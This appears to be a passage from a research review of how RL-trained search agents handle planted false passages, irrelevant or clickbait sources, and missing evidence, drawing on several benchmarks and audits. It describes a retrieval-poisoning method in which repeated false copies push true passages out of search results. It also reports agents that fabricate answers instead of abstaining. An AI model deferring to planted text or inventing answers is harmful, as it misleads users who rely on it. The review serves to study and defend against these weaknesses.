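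| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Evidence reach | 52.6% | 20.1% | 72.0% | 31.2% |
| Deference with the true passage retrieved | 39.2% | 30.8% | 27.0% | 33.7% |
| Deference without it | 52.2% | 69.7% | 56.8% | 81.9% |

With more copies of the false claim, both models retrieved the true passage much less often, and they deferred to the claim much more often when that passage was missing. When the agent had retrieved the true passage, eight copies were not clearly more persuasive than one. This is good evidence that extra copies work mainly by displacing the true passage from the search results. It doesn't show that agents give repeated copies less weight, because each query returned only three passages and the agent never saw all eight copies at once.

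Displacement does not explain why the trained agent defers more than the untrained one at eight copies, because the trained agent reached the true passage more often (31.2% against 20.1%). If it had also kept the untrained model's two rates of deference, its overall deference would have been

0.312 × 0.308 + 0.688 × 0.697 ≈ 0.58,

which is lower than the 0.62 that the same calculation gives for the untrained model. Its actual figures give 0.67. Training improved the search, which should have reduced deference, but the agent became more likely to repeat the false answer when it had found nothing better, and this outweighed the improvement.

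With one copy of the false claim, the trained agent found the true passage in 72% of runs and deferred less often when it had, which is why its overall deference fell. In both conditions, retrieving the true passage affected its answer more than it affected the untrained model's. *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed* (2026) reports something similar in a much simpler setting, where small language models were trained from scratch on puzzle games played by an ideal Bayesian player, so the right moment to abandon a prior belief was known exactly. Before reinforcement learning, the models hedged, switching after each failure about as often as the Bayesian player. Afterward they made firm decisions instead, and the paper describes them as "decisive, not stubborn". A decisive agent does badly if someone has planted the evidence in front of it, though it does well when the evidence is good.

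### Misplaced trust or poor searching

An agent that stops after one search because it believes what it read also fails to find the evidence. These two faults are hard to separate in the Flannery example. An agent that knows nothing about Hearst's career has good reason to think 1890 is likely after reading three passages that give that year, even if it counts them as one source. But the agent still had three searches left, and looking up Hearst would have taken little effort.

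Searching again helps only if the query could expose the mistake. Another question asks who wrote the song sung by the performer of "The Story". The answer is Phil Hanseroth, but the false copies name his twin brother Tim, who plays in the same band. After reading the copies, Search-R1 searched for "Tim Hanseroth", found that he writes songs for the singer Brandi Carlile, and gave his name. It had checked only that the false answer was plausible, without looking up the song itself.

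Yang, Zeng and Li also forced Search-R1 to make at least three searches before answering. With one copy of the false passage, this cut deference from 40.3% to 20.2%. With eight copies, it raised evidence reach across all questions from 14.0% to 29.5%, but deference fell only from 64.4% to 55.5%. So early stopping accounts for much of the deference to a single false passage and a smaller part of the deference to eight. Yang, Zeng and Li attribute the rest to queries that look up the false answer, as in the Hanseroth case, and to agents that give the copies' answer even after retrieving the true passage. Raising the limit from four searches to eight made little difference, because Search-R1 still stopped after about two.

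*EchoSpec* is too generous in saying that agents "weigh evidence well once they have it". Even when they had retrieved the true passage, both models in the table above gave the false answer about a third of the time with eight copies of the false claim, on questions they had previously answered correctly. The true rate of misjudgment could be higher, because the runs that retrieved the passage may have involved easier questions or an agent that was already doubtful.

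In *RAG-Stress*, Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced searching with a fixed set of documents in which they had edited one statement to support a wrong answer. They gave these documents to fifteen systems and measured each system's override rate, which is how often it adopted the wrong answer on questions it had answered correctly without documents. On TriviaQA questions, with an instruction that let the models prefer their own knowledge, the rate averaged 37.6% for four search agents trained by reinforcement learning and 24.5% for four ordinary open models of similar size. Search-R1's rate was 41.3%.

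Poor searching can't explain that difference. Training might not explain it either, because none of the ordinary models (Llama 3, Mistral, Qwen3 and Gemma 2) was Search-R1's starting point, and each system was scored on its own set of questions. Zhou and colleagues caution that the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning. It does show that search agents often abandon a correct answer for a false one when they have no search decisions to make.

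### ZeroSearch's result

ZeroSearch deferred more than any other agent at one, three and eight copies, reaching 72.9% at eight. This is surprising at first, because its training documents were the least clean. For the 7-billion-parameter version, Sun and colleagues raised the probability of "noisy" simulated documents from 0 at the start of training to 0.75 at the end.

The noisy documents they print are mostly useless rather than deceptive. For a query about who came second in the 2018 Tour de France, the documents give the prize money for second place and the winning margin, but no candidate answer. An agent can learn from such documents to keep looking until it finds a name, but this does not protect it against a document that gives the wrong name.

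Even the "useful" documents contained errors that didn't affect the reward. One correctly lists Tom Dumoulin as second in that race but puts Geraint Thomas, who won it, third. The agent would have earned the full reward on this question by copying Dumoulin's name, even if it hadn't noticed the mistake.

The simulator might also have trained the agent to expect quick answers. Because the simulator receives the reference answer, a document it writes for an early query can state the final answer outright. The false copies in the audit do the same. With eight false copies, ZeroSearch retrieved the true passage on only 7.3% of questions, compared with 13.3% for Search-R1 and 21.0% for R1-Searcher. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, where no agent could search, a version of ZeroSearch overrode slightly fewer correct answers than Search-R1 did (37.4% against 41.3%). Its poor result in the audit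 may therefore be due more to how it searches than to how it judges passages. ZeroSearch is only one agent, and it trained on five short documents per query instead of the audit's three longer passages, but its result is evidence against the idea that training on any kind of bad text makes an agent more careful.

### The loss of abstention

Yang, Zeng and Li also tested what agents do when the answer is missing. They hid the true passage, then kept searching for and hiding other passages that gave the answer until the retriever returned none. The right response was then to abstain, which the instruction allowed.

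The untrained Qwen2.5-7B model abstained on 47% of these questions. Within 100 steps of exact-match training, this fell to between 3% and 14% in three separate runs. The trained agent in the main comparison abstained on 1.4%. For example, when the corpus no longer contained the quarterback Colin Kaepernick's childhood nickname, an agent trained this way made one up.

This change is much larger and more consistent than the one in deference, and it is expected from the exact-match reward. But the untrained model didn't abstain very selectively. Every model in this test abstained only 5 to 10 percentage points more often when the evidence was missing than when it was available, so the untrained model must also have declined a large share of answerable questions.

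Average accuracy and precision on seven standard benchmarks imply that, out of every 100 questions, the untrained model got about 29 right and 41 wrong, and declined 30. After exact-match training, it got about 36 right and 62 wrong, and declined 2. Training added roughly 8 correct answers and 20 wrong ones, which is an improvement only if the harm from a wrong answer is less than about two fifths of the benefit from a correct one.

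Search-R1 could still abstain. On questions with missing evidence, it abstained 0.2% of the time with its original instruction and 36.6% of the time with an instruction that permitted abstention. The agent trained with such an instruction rarely abstained afterwards, probably because it had abstained during training and received no reward. Search-R1's training instruction never offered the option, so there was little abstaining to discourage.

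Agents that abstained more did not defer less in the audit. With eight copies of the false claim, Search-R1 deferred on 66.0% of questions when it was allowed to abstain and 64.4% when it wasn't. Another agent, which Yang, Zeng and Li trained with a penalty for wrong answers, still abstained on 32.5% of the questions with missing evidence but deferred on 69.4% with eight copies. Agents seem to abstain mainly when no retrieved text contains an answer, and the false copies always contain one.

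### Other measurements of what training changes

Zhang and colleagues found similarly low abstention in agents trained on the 2018 Wikipedia with an E5 retriever. Their instruction let agents reply "not enough information", but without a reward for doing so, agents declined between 0.2% and 1.7% of questions after training, even though only about half of their answers were correct. Some of these agents had first been trained to imitate 5,000 successful searches by a stronger model, and this had already stopped them from declining before reinforcement learning began.

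The same loss of abstention occurs without any retrieved text. In *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, Shi, Zhao and Song (2025) trained four models on about 40,000 competition maths problems. They told the models to write "I don't know" when appropriate, but rewarded only correct answers. After training, all four models refused less often on three test sets of unanswerable questions. On one set of maths word problems, the instruction-tuned Qwen2.5-7B model's refusal rate fell from 30% to 8%. These models had no search tool or corpus, so rewarding only correct answers is enough to reduce abstention, even without a clean corpus.

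After Shi, Zhao and Song replaced a tenth of the training problems with unanswerable versions and rewarded refusal of them, the same model refused 85% of the unanswerable word problems and 99% of a set of unanswerable factual questions, such as where all aliens are located. Its accuracy on a standard set of school maths problems fell from 90% to 85%. All the answerable test questions were about maths, so the model may also have begun refusing ordinary factual questions without the tests detecting it.

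Adding unanswerable training questions had less predictable effects on search agents. When Zhang and colleagues made 10% of the training questions unanswerable, an agent trained directly from Qwen2.5-7B declined to answer 6% of test questions. At 30%, it declined 52%, and its accuracy dropped from 47% to 31%. Agents that had first imitated the stronger model still answered almost every question at both levels.

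*Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* (Shao, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports a result that seems to show the opposite. The paper compares Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with four trained agents, including Search-R1 and ReSearch, on seven question-answering benchmarks. A language model labelled whether the evidence an agent had retrieved was clear and sufficient. The rate of answering without ever having found such evidence fell from 63.1% for the untrained model to 35.3% for the trained agents, while the rate of failing to answer despite having found it rose from 3.0% to 8.5%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning made the agents better at deciding when to answer.

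This is compatible with the loss of abstention, because the two studies count different things. Yang, Zeng and Li counted explicit refusals, while Shao and colleagues counted answers given without good evidence, which an agent can reduce by searching until it finds good evidence. Trained agents search more. In the *EchoSpec* tests with the BGE retriever, Search-R1 averaged 2.56 searches on the clean corpus, compared with 1.22 for the untrained model. An agent that runs out of turns without answering would also count as cautious in Shao and colleagues' figures, even if it never decided to abstain.

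Their choice of questions may also have made the trained agents look better than they were. They removed questions on which an agent had earned full credit for a speculative answer while a stronger model declined to answer. One example was "Who developed the CPU?", to which an agent had confidently answered "John von Neumann". Removing such questions makes the benchmark a fairer test of knowledge, but it also excludes some of the guesses that should be counted when measuring overconfidence.

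Shao and colleagues' labels also don't depend on whether the retrieved text is true. A false passage saying that Hearst entered publishing in 1890 would probably count as clear and sufficient evidence, so an agent could believe it and still get credit for waiting until it had found support. Their result is good evidence that training teaches agents to look for a passage that answers the question before they respond, and the audit tested what happens when that passage is false.

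## Responses to sources that look unreliable, are irrelevant or are false

In the *EchoSpec* audit, the false passages read just like the true ones, so agents had little basis for telling them apart. A direct test of whether agents distinguish between sources needs sources that look different. Rousseau and colleagues' *DeepStress* provides these by replacing the search engine with a language model that writes a new document for every query. Search-R1 did about equally well whether the documents all seemed to come from respectable websites or all from junk ones. The agent ignored the signs of unreliability, but this did no harm because the documents were true in both cases.

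### How DeepStress works

Six of the twelve systems are OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5-mini, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Search-R1, AutoRefine and the local version of ASearcher were all trained on the 2018 version of Wikipedia. SpiqaDR is Rousseau and colleagues' own 3-billion-parameter agent, trained to search a collection of machine-learning papers. DR Tulu, an 8-billion-parameter agent trained to write long reports with citations, appears twice, once with its written reasoning suppressed.

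Each system attempted 200 questions from HotpotQA and 200 from a harder set, *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025), which pairs questions whose answers are short but difficult to find with a fixed collection of documents. An agent could search up to 100 times per question, and each search returned one document of about 100 words, roughly the length of a wiki-18 passage.

The simulator controls whether each document is accurate, whether it is relevant and whether it looks trustworthy. The model writes accurate documents from the dataset's own evidence and false ones by introducing severe errors. Irrelevant documents cover the evidence for an unrelated question. For documents that look untrustworthy, the simulator picks a domain from a list of fake and misleading websites and tells the model to imitate clickbait. For a query about Debussy's orchestral innovations, the accurate clickbait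 document begins "OMG you won't believe how Debussy totally changed the game". The false document, written in a sober style, describes Debussy as a Baroque composer who wrote only for the harpsichord, and the irrelevant one is about a siege of Sparta.

Rousseau and colleagues varied one property at a time, so that all, half or none of the documents had it, while all of them had the other two. Three people checked a sample of 50 documents, and their judgments matched the intended appearance 96.4% of the time and the intended accuracy 85.5% of the time. Most disagreements about accuracy concerned documents that were supposed to be true, so even the best condition probably contained some errors.

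The simulator makes evidence much easier to find than it is in practice. On the real BrowseComp-Plus collection, a Search-R1 agent using BM25 answered only 3.86% of questions correctly. With good simulated documents, Search-R1 averaged 80.2% over the two question sets, so it must have answered at least 60% of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly, even if it got every question in the other set right. The easier search is useful because poor searching can explain much less of an agent's failure in the simulator than in the audit.

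### Sources that look unreliable

The table compares outcomes when all the documents looked credible with outcomes when they all looked disreputable. The documents were relevant and accurate in both cases. Figures are percentages of the 400 questions.

| System | Correct | Declined | Ran out of searches | No valid final answer | Wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 80.2 → 79.0 | 0.2 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 19.5 → 21.0 |
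| AutoRefine | 67.4 → 70.2 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 18.2 → 13.8 | 14.4 → 16.0 |
| SpiqaDR | 61.0 → 63.7 | 8.5 → 6.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 30.5 → 29.8 |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 71.0 → 62.0 | 14.0 → 22.5 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 15.0 → 15.5 |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 63.2 → 33.0 | 1.0 → 0.2 | 32.0 → 62.7 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 3.8 → 4.0 |
| DR Tulu | 59.8 → 40.9 | 0.0 → 0.3 | 1.0 → 3.8 | 10.8 → 34.6 | 28.4 → 20.5 |

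Search-R1's accuracy did not change detectably when half the documents looked disreputable. It was 78.2%, and each accuracy figure has a margin of error of about 4 points. GPT-5-mini, by contrast, declined to answer more often at low effort, and at high effort it kept searching, presumably for a better source, until it reached the limit.

Search-R1 answered more questions correctly in the disreputable condition than any of the other eleven systems. GPT-5-mini was cautious and gave fewer correct answers as a result, but no fewer wrong ones. Caution can still be a good policy, since real websites that look like these are usually less accurate.

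Search-R1 can answer 32% of HotpotQA questions without searching, so HotpotQA alone would leave some doubt about whether it was relying on the documents. BrowseComp-Plus mostly removes that doubt. Search-R1 answered none of the BrowseComp-Plus questions correctly without searching. Its overall accuracy of 79.0% means that it answered at least 58% of them when every source looked disreputable, so it must have taken those answers from the clickbait.

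Search-R1 may not have seen the web addresses, because each system received documents in its own usual format, but the sensational writing was in the text itself. Rousseau and colleagues describe some of the warning signs as almost caricatures, and an agent that misses these will probably also miss subtler ones. GPT-5-mini's wariness may not extend to ordinary websites. In pilot experiments for *The Synthetic Web* (2026), which tests agents on an artificial internet, models struggled to distinguish websites of medium credibility from those of high or low credibility.

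The experiment also never gives an agent a credible source and a disreputable one that contradicts it. When half the documents looked unreliable, both halves were accurate, so an agent had nothing to gain by preferring one half to the other. The results therefore show whether an agent becomes more cautious when its sources look unreliable, but not whether it would choose the more credible source when two disagree.

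ASearcher's accuracy didn't fall either (16.5% and 17.8%), but this means little because even good documents gave it no overall benefit. Without searching, it also averaged 16.5% (33% on HotpotQA and 0% on BrowseComp-Plus). It often failed to produce a valid final answer.

### Irrelevant and false documents

Search-R1 ignored how reliable sources looked without any harm to its answers, but its tendency to answer rather than decline led to errors. When all the documents were irrelevant, its wrong answers rose from 19.5% to 79.2%. It never declined to answer, although it used up all 100 searches on 6.2% of questions. The next table compares these results with those for documents that were all relevant but false. The remaining runs ended without a valid answer.

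| System | Irrelevant: correct | Irrelevant: wrong | Irrelevant: declined or ran out | False: correct | False: wrong | False: declined or ran out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-R1 | 14.5% | 79.2% | 6.2% | 10.5% | 89.5% | 0.0% |
| SpiqaDR | 4.5% | 52.2% | 43.2% | 4.8% | 79.8% | 15.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, low effort | 31.2% | 24.8% | 44.0% | 29.0% | 26.0% | 45.0% |
| GPT-5-mini, high effort | 24.0% | 5.2% | 70.8% | 24.2% | 8.2% | 67.5% |
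| DR Tulu | 11.6% | 33.8% | 18.4% | 11.1% | 59.1% | 2.5% |

Jin and colleagues' instruction for Search-R1 doesn't include the option of declining, and in the *EchoSpec* tests the agent declined far more often when given an instruction that did. But the instruction for the GPT-5 systems doesn't include that option either. It only tells the model to search for information in order to respond to the user.

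False documents produced more wrong answers than irrelevant ones in every row of the table. This result fits the earlier argument that training on Wikipedia gives agents plenty of practice with useless passages but almost none with false ones.

The HotpotQA results give a rough idea of how often false documents displaced a correct answer from memory. Search-R1 answered 32% of these questions correctly without searching. It could have answered at most 29% correctly with irrelevant documents, which is nearly the same, but at most 21% with false documents, a loss of at least a third of its correct answers. GPT-5-mini at medium effort fell from 65.5% without searching to 60% with false documents, a loss of about a twelfth. These are net changes, so each system may have abandoned more correct answers than this and gained others.

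HotpotQA is also an awkward test for agents that trained on it. Rousseau and colleagues' breakdown by difficulty implies that their 200 questions included 39 easy, 127 medium and 34 hard ones. According to Yang, Qi and colleagues' *HotpotQA* (2018), all the easy and medium questions are in the training set. The three levels occur there in almost exactly the same proportions as in the sample, so the whole sample probably came from that set. Search-R1 and AutoRefine trained on it and may already have seen many of the questions.

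No agent could answer the BrowseComp-Plus questions from memory. Given only false or only irrelevant documents, the twelve agents averaged less than 0.5% correct, so the best response was to decline. They declined about a third of the time on average, and gave a wrong answer in 41% of runs with false documents and 30% of runs with irrelevant ones.

When only half the documents were false, an agent could do better by searching again to see which claims recurred, because the true documents all drew on the same evidence while the simulator made up new errors for each false one. Under Pham Van and Tran's linear formula, an agent that read one document per question and never compared sources would have an accuracy halfway between its results with all-true and all-false documents.

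| System | Accuracy with half the documents false | Halfway point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoRefine | 36.0% | 37.0% |
| Search-R1 | 51.0% | 45.4% |
| GPT-5-mini, medium effort | 68.2% | 55.8% |
| GPT-5-nano, high effort | 67.0% | 50.8% |

The two GPT-5 systems scored well above the halfway point, probably because they compared several documents. Search-R1 scored only slightly above it, and AutoRefine did not exceed it. Some of the GPT-5 systems' advantage may come from memorized knowledge, since contradictory search results could lead a model to rely on it.

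### The reliability-aware score

Rousseau and colleagues' reliability-aware score gives an agent credit for declining to answer when the evidence is bad. When the documents all look unreliable, are all irrelevant or are all false, declining earns as much credit as a correct answer. Running out of searches earns the same credit as declining, and an answer in an invalid format earns none.

Search-R1's score fell from 0.80 with good documents to 0.37 with bad ones. The lower figure is an average over the three worst conditions, and the published outcomes show how much each contributed:

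(0.79 + 0.21 + 0.11) / 3 ≈ 0.37.

The 0.79 is for documents that only looked unreliable, the 0.21 for irrelevant documents and the 0.11 for false ones. Almost all of the fall therefore comes from confident wrong answers when the documents were irrelevant or false, rather than from the agent's indifference to how its sources look.

The score gives generous credit to agents that never reach an answer. When GPT-5-mini at high effort met true documents on disreputable websites, its share of correct answers roughly halved, but its score rose from 0.63 to 0.96 because it received full credit for using up its 100 searches. Rousseau and colleagues acknowledge that admitting uncertainty may be better than searching until the limit, and suggest giving less credit for reaching the limit. With half credit, GPT-5-mini's score in this condition would be about 0.65, still slightly above 0.63. An agent that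 declined every question would get a perfect score in the three worst conditions and zero when the documents were good, so the score needs to be read alongside accuracy.

The GPT-5 systems' published averages are also hard to reconcile with their outcome rates. Rousseau and colleagues report a score of 0.90 for GPT-5-mini at low effort with bad documents, but applying the formula to the outcome rates gives about 0.78. Both figures are well above Search-R1's.

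### Signs of doubt in the agents' reasoning

A model could notice that a source looks bad and use it anyway. To find out whether agents noticed, Rousseau and colleagues had a language model read 15,400 randomly chosen reasoning steps and mark any that expressed concern about a document's credibility, relevance or accuracy. Search-R1 and AutoRefine almost never expressed such concern. This is more surprising for AutoRefine, which writes a digest of its documents after each search, but the reward that Shi and colleagues chose does not reward comments about the source in the digest.

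When all the documents were irrelevant, SpiqaDR flagged this in nearly 80% of the sampled steps on BrowseComp-Plus and nearly all of them on HotpotQA, but it still gave a wrong answer to more than half the questions. It rarely mentioned credibility or accuracy. Comparisons with the GPT-5 systems are less reliable because OpenAI releases only summaries of their reasoning.

The agents' queries also indicate what they noticed. When sources looked disreputable, the GPT-5 systems and DR Tulu more often searched for a particular website or publication, and slightly more often added words such as "official". Training with a local copy of Wikipedia gives an agent no reason to learn to change its queries in these ways.

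DR Tulu's lower accuracy with disreputable sources may partly reflect caution, but most of the drop came from runs that ended without a valid answer. Rousseau and colleagues interpret these failures as difficulty following the required format reliably. When they suppressed the agent's reasoning, far fewer runs ended this way. Disreputable sources still lowered its accuracy from 55.1% to 41.9%, mainly because it ran out of searches more often, so it seems to show some wariness apart from the formatting problem.

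### Other differences between the systems

Rousseau and colleagues conclude that narrow rewards tend to produce brittle agents, and that the scale and diversity of GPT-5's training make it more robust. This is plausible, but their comparison can't separate the effect of the reward from several other differences between the agents. All four agents that ignored the appearance of their sources started from Qwen2.5 models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and none of the agents that reacted did.

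*DR Tulu* differs from Search-R1 in its base model, teacher, questions, reward and source of text. Shao, Asai and colleagues (2025) started from the newer Qwen3-8B and first trained it to imitate about 16,000 searches and answers by GPT-5. They then applied reinforcement learning with live Google results, web pages and scientific papers, using questions that call for long answers. A language model graded those answers against a list of criteria that changed during training. Training on the live web gave DR Tulu little protection against false documents. When given only false documents, it answered about as many questions correctly as Search-R1 did, and many of the runs in which it avoided a wrong answer produced no valid answer.

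SpiqaDR was trained on scientific papers instead of Wikipedia, but it also ignored how its sources looked. This shows that the behavior isn't specific to agents trained on encyclopedias. Training on clean text could still be the cause, since the scientific papers were presumably also free of clickbait. SpiqaDR also had a different reward, which depended on finding the right papers and on how closely the final report matched a reference text.

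The most useful comparison would be with the same models before search training. Rousseau and colleagues tested such Qwen2.5 models, but published only averages over the three properties. The 7-billion-parameter model answered 63% of questions correctly with good documents and an average of 29% in the three worst conditions. If disreputable-looking sources had left its accuracy at 63%, it would have needed about 12% in each of the other two conditions to average 29%, which is close to Search-R1's 14.5% and 10.5%. If they had reduced its accuracy to 50%, it would have needed to answer about 37% of HotpotQA questions from memory, more than Search-R1 could. The model therefore probably ignored how reputable sources looked even before search training, in which case the training didn't cause this indifference.

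Training seems to have made the agent less willing to decline. In the worst conditions, the untrained model's reliability-aware score was 0.42 or 0.45, depending on how Rousseau and colleagues calculated it, even though it gave fewer correct answers than Search-R1. Declining or running out of searches contributed at least 0.13 of that score, compared with about 0.02 of Search-R1's. The comparison isn't exact, because the untrained model was the instruction-tuned version and Search-R1 may have started from the base version. Yang, Zeng and Li also found less abstention after training than before it.

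None of these comparisons changes the training text while keeping everything else the same. A small experiment in *SOAR* (2026) comes closer. It replaced the correct evidence with misleading information in 5% of the training samples, using questions that the model could already answer from memory. Search-R1's "fabrication rate" then rose from 16.1% to 18.2%, which *SOAR* attributes to a learned distrust of external sources. The change is small and could have other causes. If the explanation is right, the training would have lowered the agent's default trust in retrieved text without improving its source discrimination.

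## Accuracy gains on live web search and what they show

In published tests, search agents trained on Wikipedia usually do better on the live web, even though search results there regularly include content farms and machine-written sites. This is the best evidence against the worry that training on Wikipedia makes agents dangerously credulous, although most of it concerns how well agents search rather than how well they judge what they read.

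### Wikipedia-trained agents with a live search engine

Song and colleagues tested R1-Searcher on Bamboogle, a set of 125 multi-hop questions such as who was president of the United States in the year Citibank was founded. They connected the 7-billion-parameter Qwen agent, which had only ever searched a 2019 copy of Wikipedia, to Google without further training. They report an improvement of 18.2% over the same agent searching the Wikipedia copy, and of 11.4% over Search-o1, a method that prompts a 32-billion-parameter model to search online without training it to do so.

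These percentages are relative. The local score was 52.8%, or 66 of the 125 questions, and the only whole number of correct answers that fits an 18.2% gain is 78, or 62.4%. The agent therefore answered 12 more questions correctly with Google. If the two scores came from separate samples of this size, the margin of error on the difference would be about 12 percentage points, which is more than the 9.6-point gain. The real margin is probably smaller because both scores used the same questions, but a test of 125 questions is still weak evidence.

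In a broader test, Jin, Yoon and colleagues took the three agents from their wiki-18 experiment that had learned to search and ran each one with each of the three training tools and with Google. The test had 512 questions: all of Bamboogle, 189 short factual questions from SimpleQA, and 198 graduate-level science questions from GPQA, which was designed to resist web search. Every tool returned three passages of about 200 tokens.

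| Tool used in the test | Bamboogle, agent trained with BM25 | Bamboogle, agent trained with approximate E5 | Bamboogle, agent trained with exact E5 | GPQA, average of the agents | SimpleQA, average of the agents |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| BM25 | 28.0% | 24.0% | 31.2% | 29.5% | 25.4% |
| E5, approximate | 43.2% | 40.0% | 40.0% | 29.3% | 17.5% |
| E5, exact | 42.4% | 44.0% | 42.4% | 29.5% | 25.9% |
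| Google | 49.6% | 52.8% | 56.0% | 31.3% | 58.2% |

Jin, Yoon and colleagues conclude that agents cope well with a search tool they didn't train with, and that stronger tools give better results. The table mostly supports this, though approximate E5 did worse than BM25 on SimpleQA. The tool used in training mattered much less than the tool used in the test. With Google as the test tool, the three agents' Bamboogle scores differed by at most 6.4 points, or eight questions.

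*SAGE* (2026) reports a similar transfer from Wikipedia to the web on harder questions. It trained agents with Wikipedia retrieval, then replaced the retriever with Google for 103 questions from GAIA, a test for general-purpose assistants. Agents trained on *SAGE*'s machine-written questions beat those trained on the best existing question set by a relative 36% at 3 billion parameters and 50% at 7 billion.

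The agent could not have scored this well if it trusted retrieved text so much that ordinary web results ruined its answers. On questions like these, any harm from unreliable pages must have been smaller than the benefit of a better search engine.

### What the scores measure

Accuracy can rise even when false pages mislead an agent more often. Suppose an agent treats every relevant page it finds as true. On Wikipedia it finds a relevant page for 50% of questions, and 97% of those pages are right, so it answers 48.5% of questions correctly. On the web it finds one for 65% of questions, and 92% of those pages are right, so it answers 59.8% correctly. Its accuracy is about 11 points higher on the web, although false pages mislead it on 5.2% of questions there, compared with 1.5% on Wikipedia.

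These numbers are invented, but the results across question sets suggest that better evidence produced the gains. Searching with Google more than doubled the average score on SimpleQA, a set of questions whose answers are often stated outright on a web page. It hardly changed the GPQA score, which was not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four options.

Bamboogle's questions also have short, settled answers that good pages repeat. Many websites give the year Citibank was founded, and hardly anyone profits from giving the wrong year. But pages about whether a supplement relieves joint pain, or what a bill now before parliament would do to rents, are often written to sell something or argue for one side, and some will be out of date. An agent's score on Bamboogle is very weak evidence of how it would handle questions on such subjects.

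In the R1-Searcher test, the web pages were long, so Song and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini summarise them and gave the agent only the summaries. With the local corpus, the agent read the original 100-word passages. A summary may leave out advertising and strange claims, and it may turn a sales page into neutral, encyclopedia-like prose. GPT-4o-mini may therefore have done some of the filtering that would otherwise be credited to the agent. It could also have added some of its own knowledge to the summaries, though probably not much, since by the same measure it answered only 24% of Bamboogle correctly without searching.

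The agents that Jin, Yoon and colleagues tested had no such helper, but they read only short extracts from Google's top three results. Google's ranking had already done much of the selection.

### DeepResearcher

Some research groups have moved training itself to the live web. Zheng, Fu and colleagues (2025) object in *DeepResearcher* that a frozen corpus assumes all the necessary information is in it. On the real web, information may be missing, outdated or scattered across subjects, and an agent has to deal with noisy results and pages in many formats. These objections mostly concern coverage and messy data, and have little to do with deception.

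The agent is based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and may use its tools up to ten times per question. A search returns the title, address and a snippet for each of about ten results. The agent chooses which pages to open, and a separate reading agent reads them segment by segment, notes anything relevant to the question, and decides when to stop. The main agent receives only these notes. The reward is the answer's word overlap with the reference answer, or −1 if the output is badly formatted.

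The 80,000 training questions come from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, HotpotQA and 2WikiMultiHopQA, so even an agent that searches the open web is trained to give answers that mostly come from Wikipedia. Zheng and colleagues also removed time-sensitive questions, such as who currently runs Apple, and subjective ones, such as which smartphone is best. This makes sense when the reward depends on one stable answer, but it removes many of the questions on which the web is least trustworthy.

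Another filter may have encouraged the agent to defer to retrieved text. Zheng and colleagues wanted the agent to search rather than recite, so they dropped every question that the untrained model answered correctly from memory in any of ten attempts. As a result, the agent's memory was almost never right when it disagreed with a page. False pages that contradict something the agent knows are among the easier ones to catch, but the agent got hardly any practice at catching them in training.

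Training on the web could still teach an agent to tell reliable sources from unreliable ones, which training on wiki-18 can't. The agent sees web addresses, and if some sites often give wrong answers, attempts that avoid them will earn more reward. The published scores don't show whether this happened. The table gives the percentage of answers that GPT-4o-mini judged correct. WebFilter, in the last row, is a later agent.

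| Agent | Where it searched in the test | Natural Questions | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA | Bamboogle |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Search-o1, no search training | Local corpus | 57.4 | 40.8 | 32.8 | 38.4 |
| Search-o1, no search training | Open web | 55.1 | 42.4 | 37.7 | 53.6 |
| Search-R1 (base version) | Local Wikipedia | 60.0 | 63.0 | 47.9 | 57.6 |
| R1-Searcher | Wikipedia pages, through Bing | 52.3 | 53.1 | 65.8 | 65.6 |
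| DeepResearcher | Open web | 61.9 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 72.8 |
| WebFilter | Open web | 63.1 | 65.2 | 67.5 | 74.3 |

DeepResearcher beat Search-R1 by 15.2 points on Bamboogle. But Search-o1, which had no search training, also gained 15.2 points there when Zheng and colleagues moved it from the local corpus to the web, so web access could account for the whole gap. On Natural Questions and HotpotQA, where Wikipedia has the answers, DeepResearcher's lead was under 2 points, and Search-R1 was ahead when answers were scored by word overlap.

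Zheng and colleagues put more weight on the comparison with R1-Searcher, which trained on a local corpus but could search online in their test. DeepResearcher's lead of 7.2 points on Bamboogle, or nine questions, is their main evidence that training on the real web matters. By their own description, though, every query R1-Searcher sent to Bing was restricted to English Wikipedia, so it never searched the open web, and it received summaries of the first three pages. It had also trained on about a tenth as many questions as DeepResearcher.

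Two printed transcripts show DeepResearcher behaving in ways that sound like better judgement. In one, it finds the right answer with its first tool call and goes on to check it, and in the other it declines to answer because it hasn't found what it needs. These are single cases, with no count of how often the agent did either and no comparison with a Wikipedia-trained agent.

### WebFilter

Dai and colleagues address trust more directly. They trained their agent, WebFilter, on the live web so it could learn to avoid misinformation by using search operators, such as website and date filters, which local tools lack. In its instructions, they explained these operators and told it to favour trusted domains such as wikipedia.org and gov.cn.

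Two additions to the reward encourage the agent to use what it has been told. If an answer would otherwise earn nothing, the agent still gets 0.1 for having put an operator in any of its queries. A larger Qwen model also judges each attempt, and the usual reward becomes

0.4 × (answer judged correct) + 0.2 × (operators judged helpful) + 0.4 × (word overlap).

The 0.1 bonus only loosely measures how careful an agent is about sources, because a query can earn it by using the minus sign or the word AND without restricting its sources.

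Dai and colleagues trained versions with and without these additions. The bonus alone raised the share of queries with operators from under 10% to over 75%, but accuracy on Bamboogle went from 65.8% to 65.2%. Accuracy reached 74.3% only after they added the larger model's judgement. That judgement also rewards correct answers whose wording differs from the reference, so the improvement may come as much from fairer marking during training as from better use of sources.

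The gain most likely to come from choosing sources is on 2WikiMultiHopQA, where the bonus alone raised accuracy from 58.2% to 65.3%. Even this is weak evidence that the agent judges reliability, because the answers in that set come from Wikipedia, and a query restricted to Wikipedia searches the same source the question writers used.

 Learning where answers tend to be is useful, but a false page on a favoured site would still get through.

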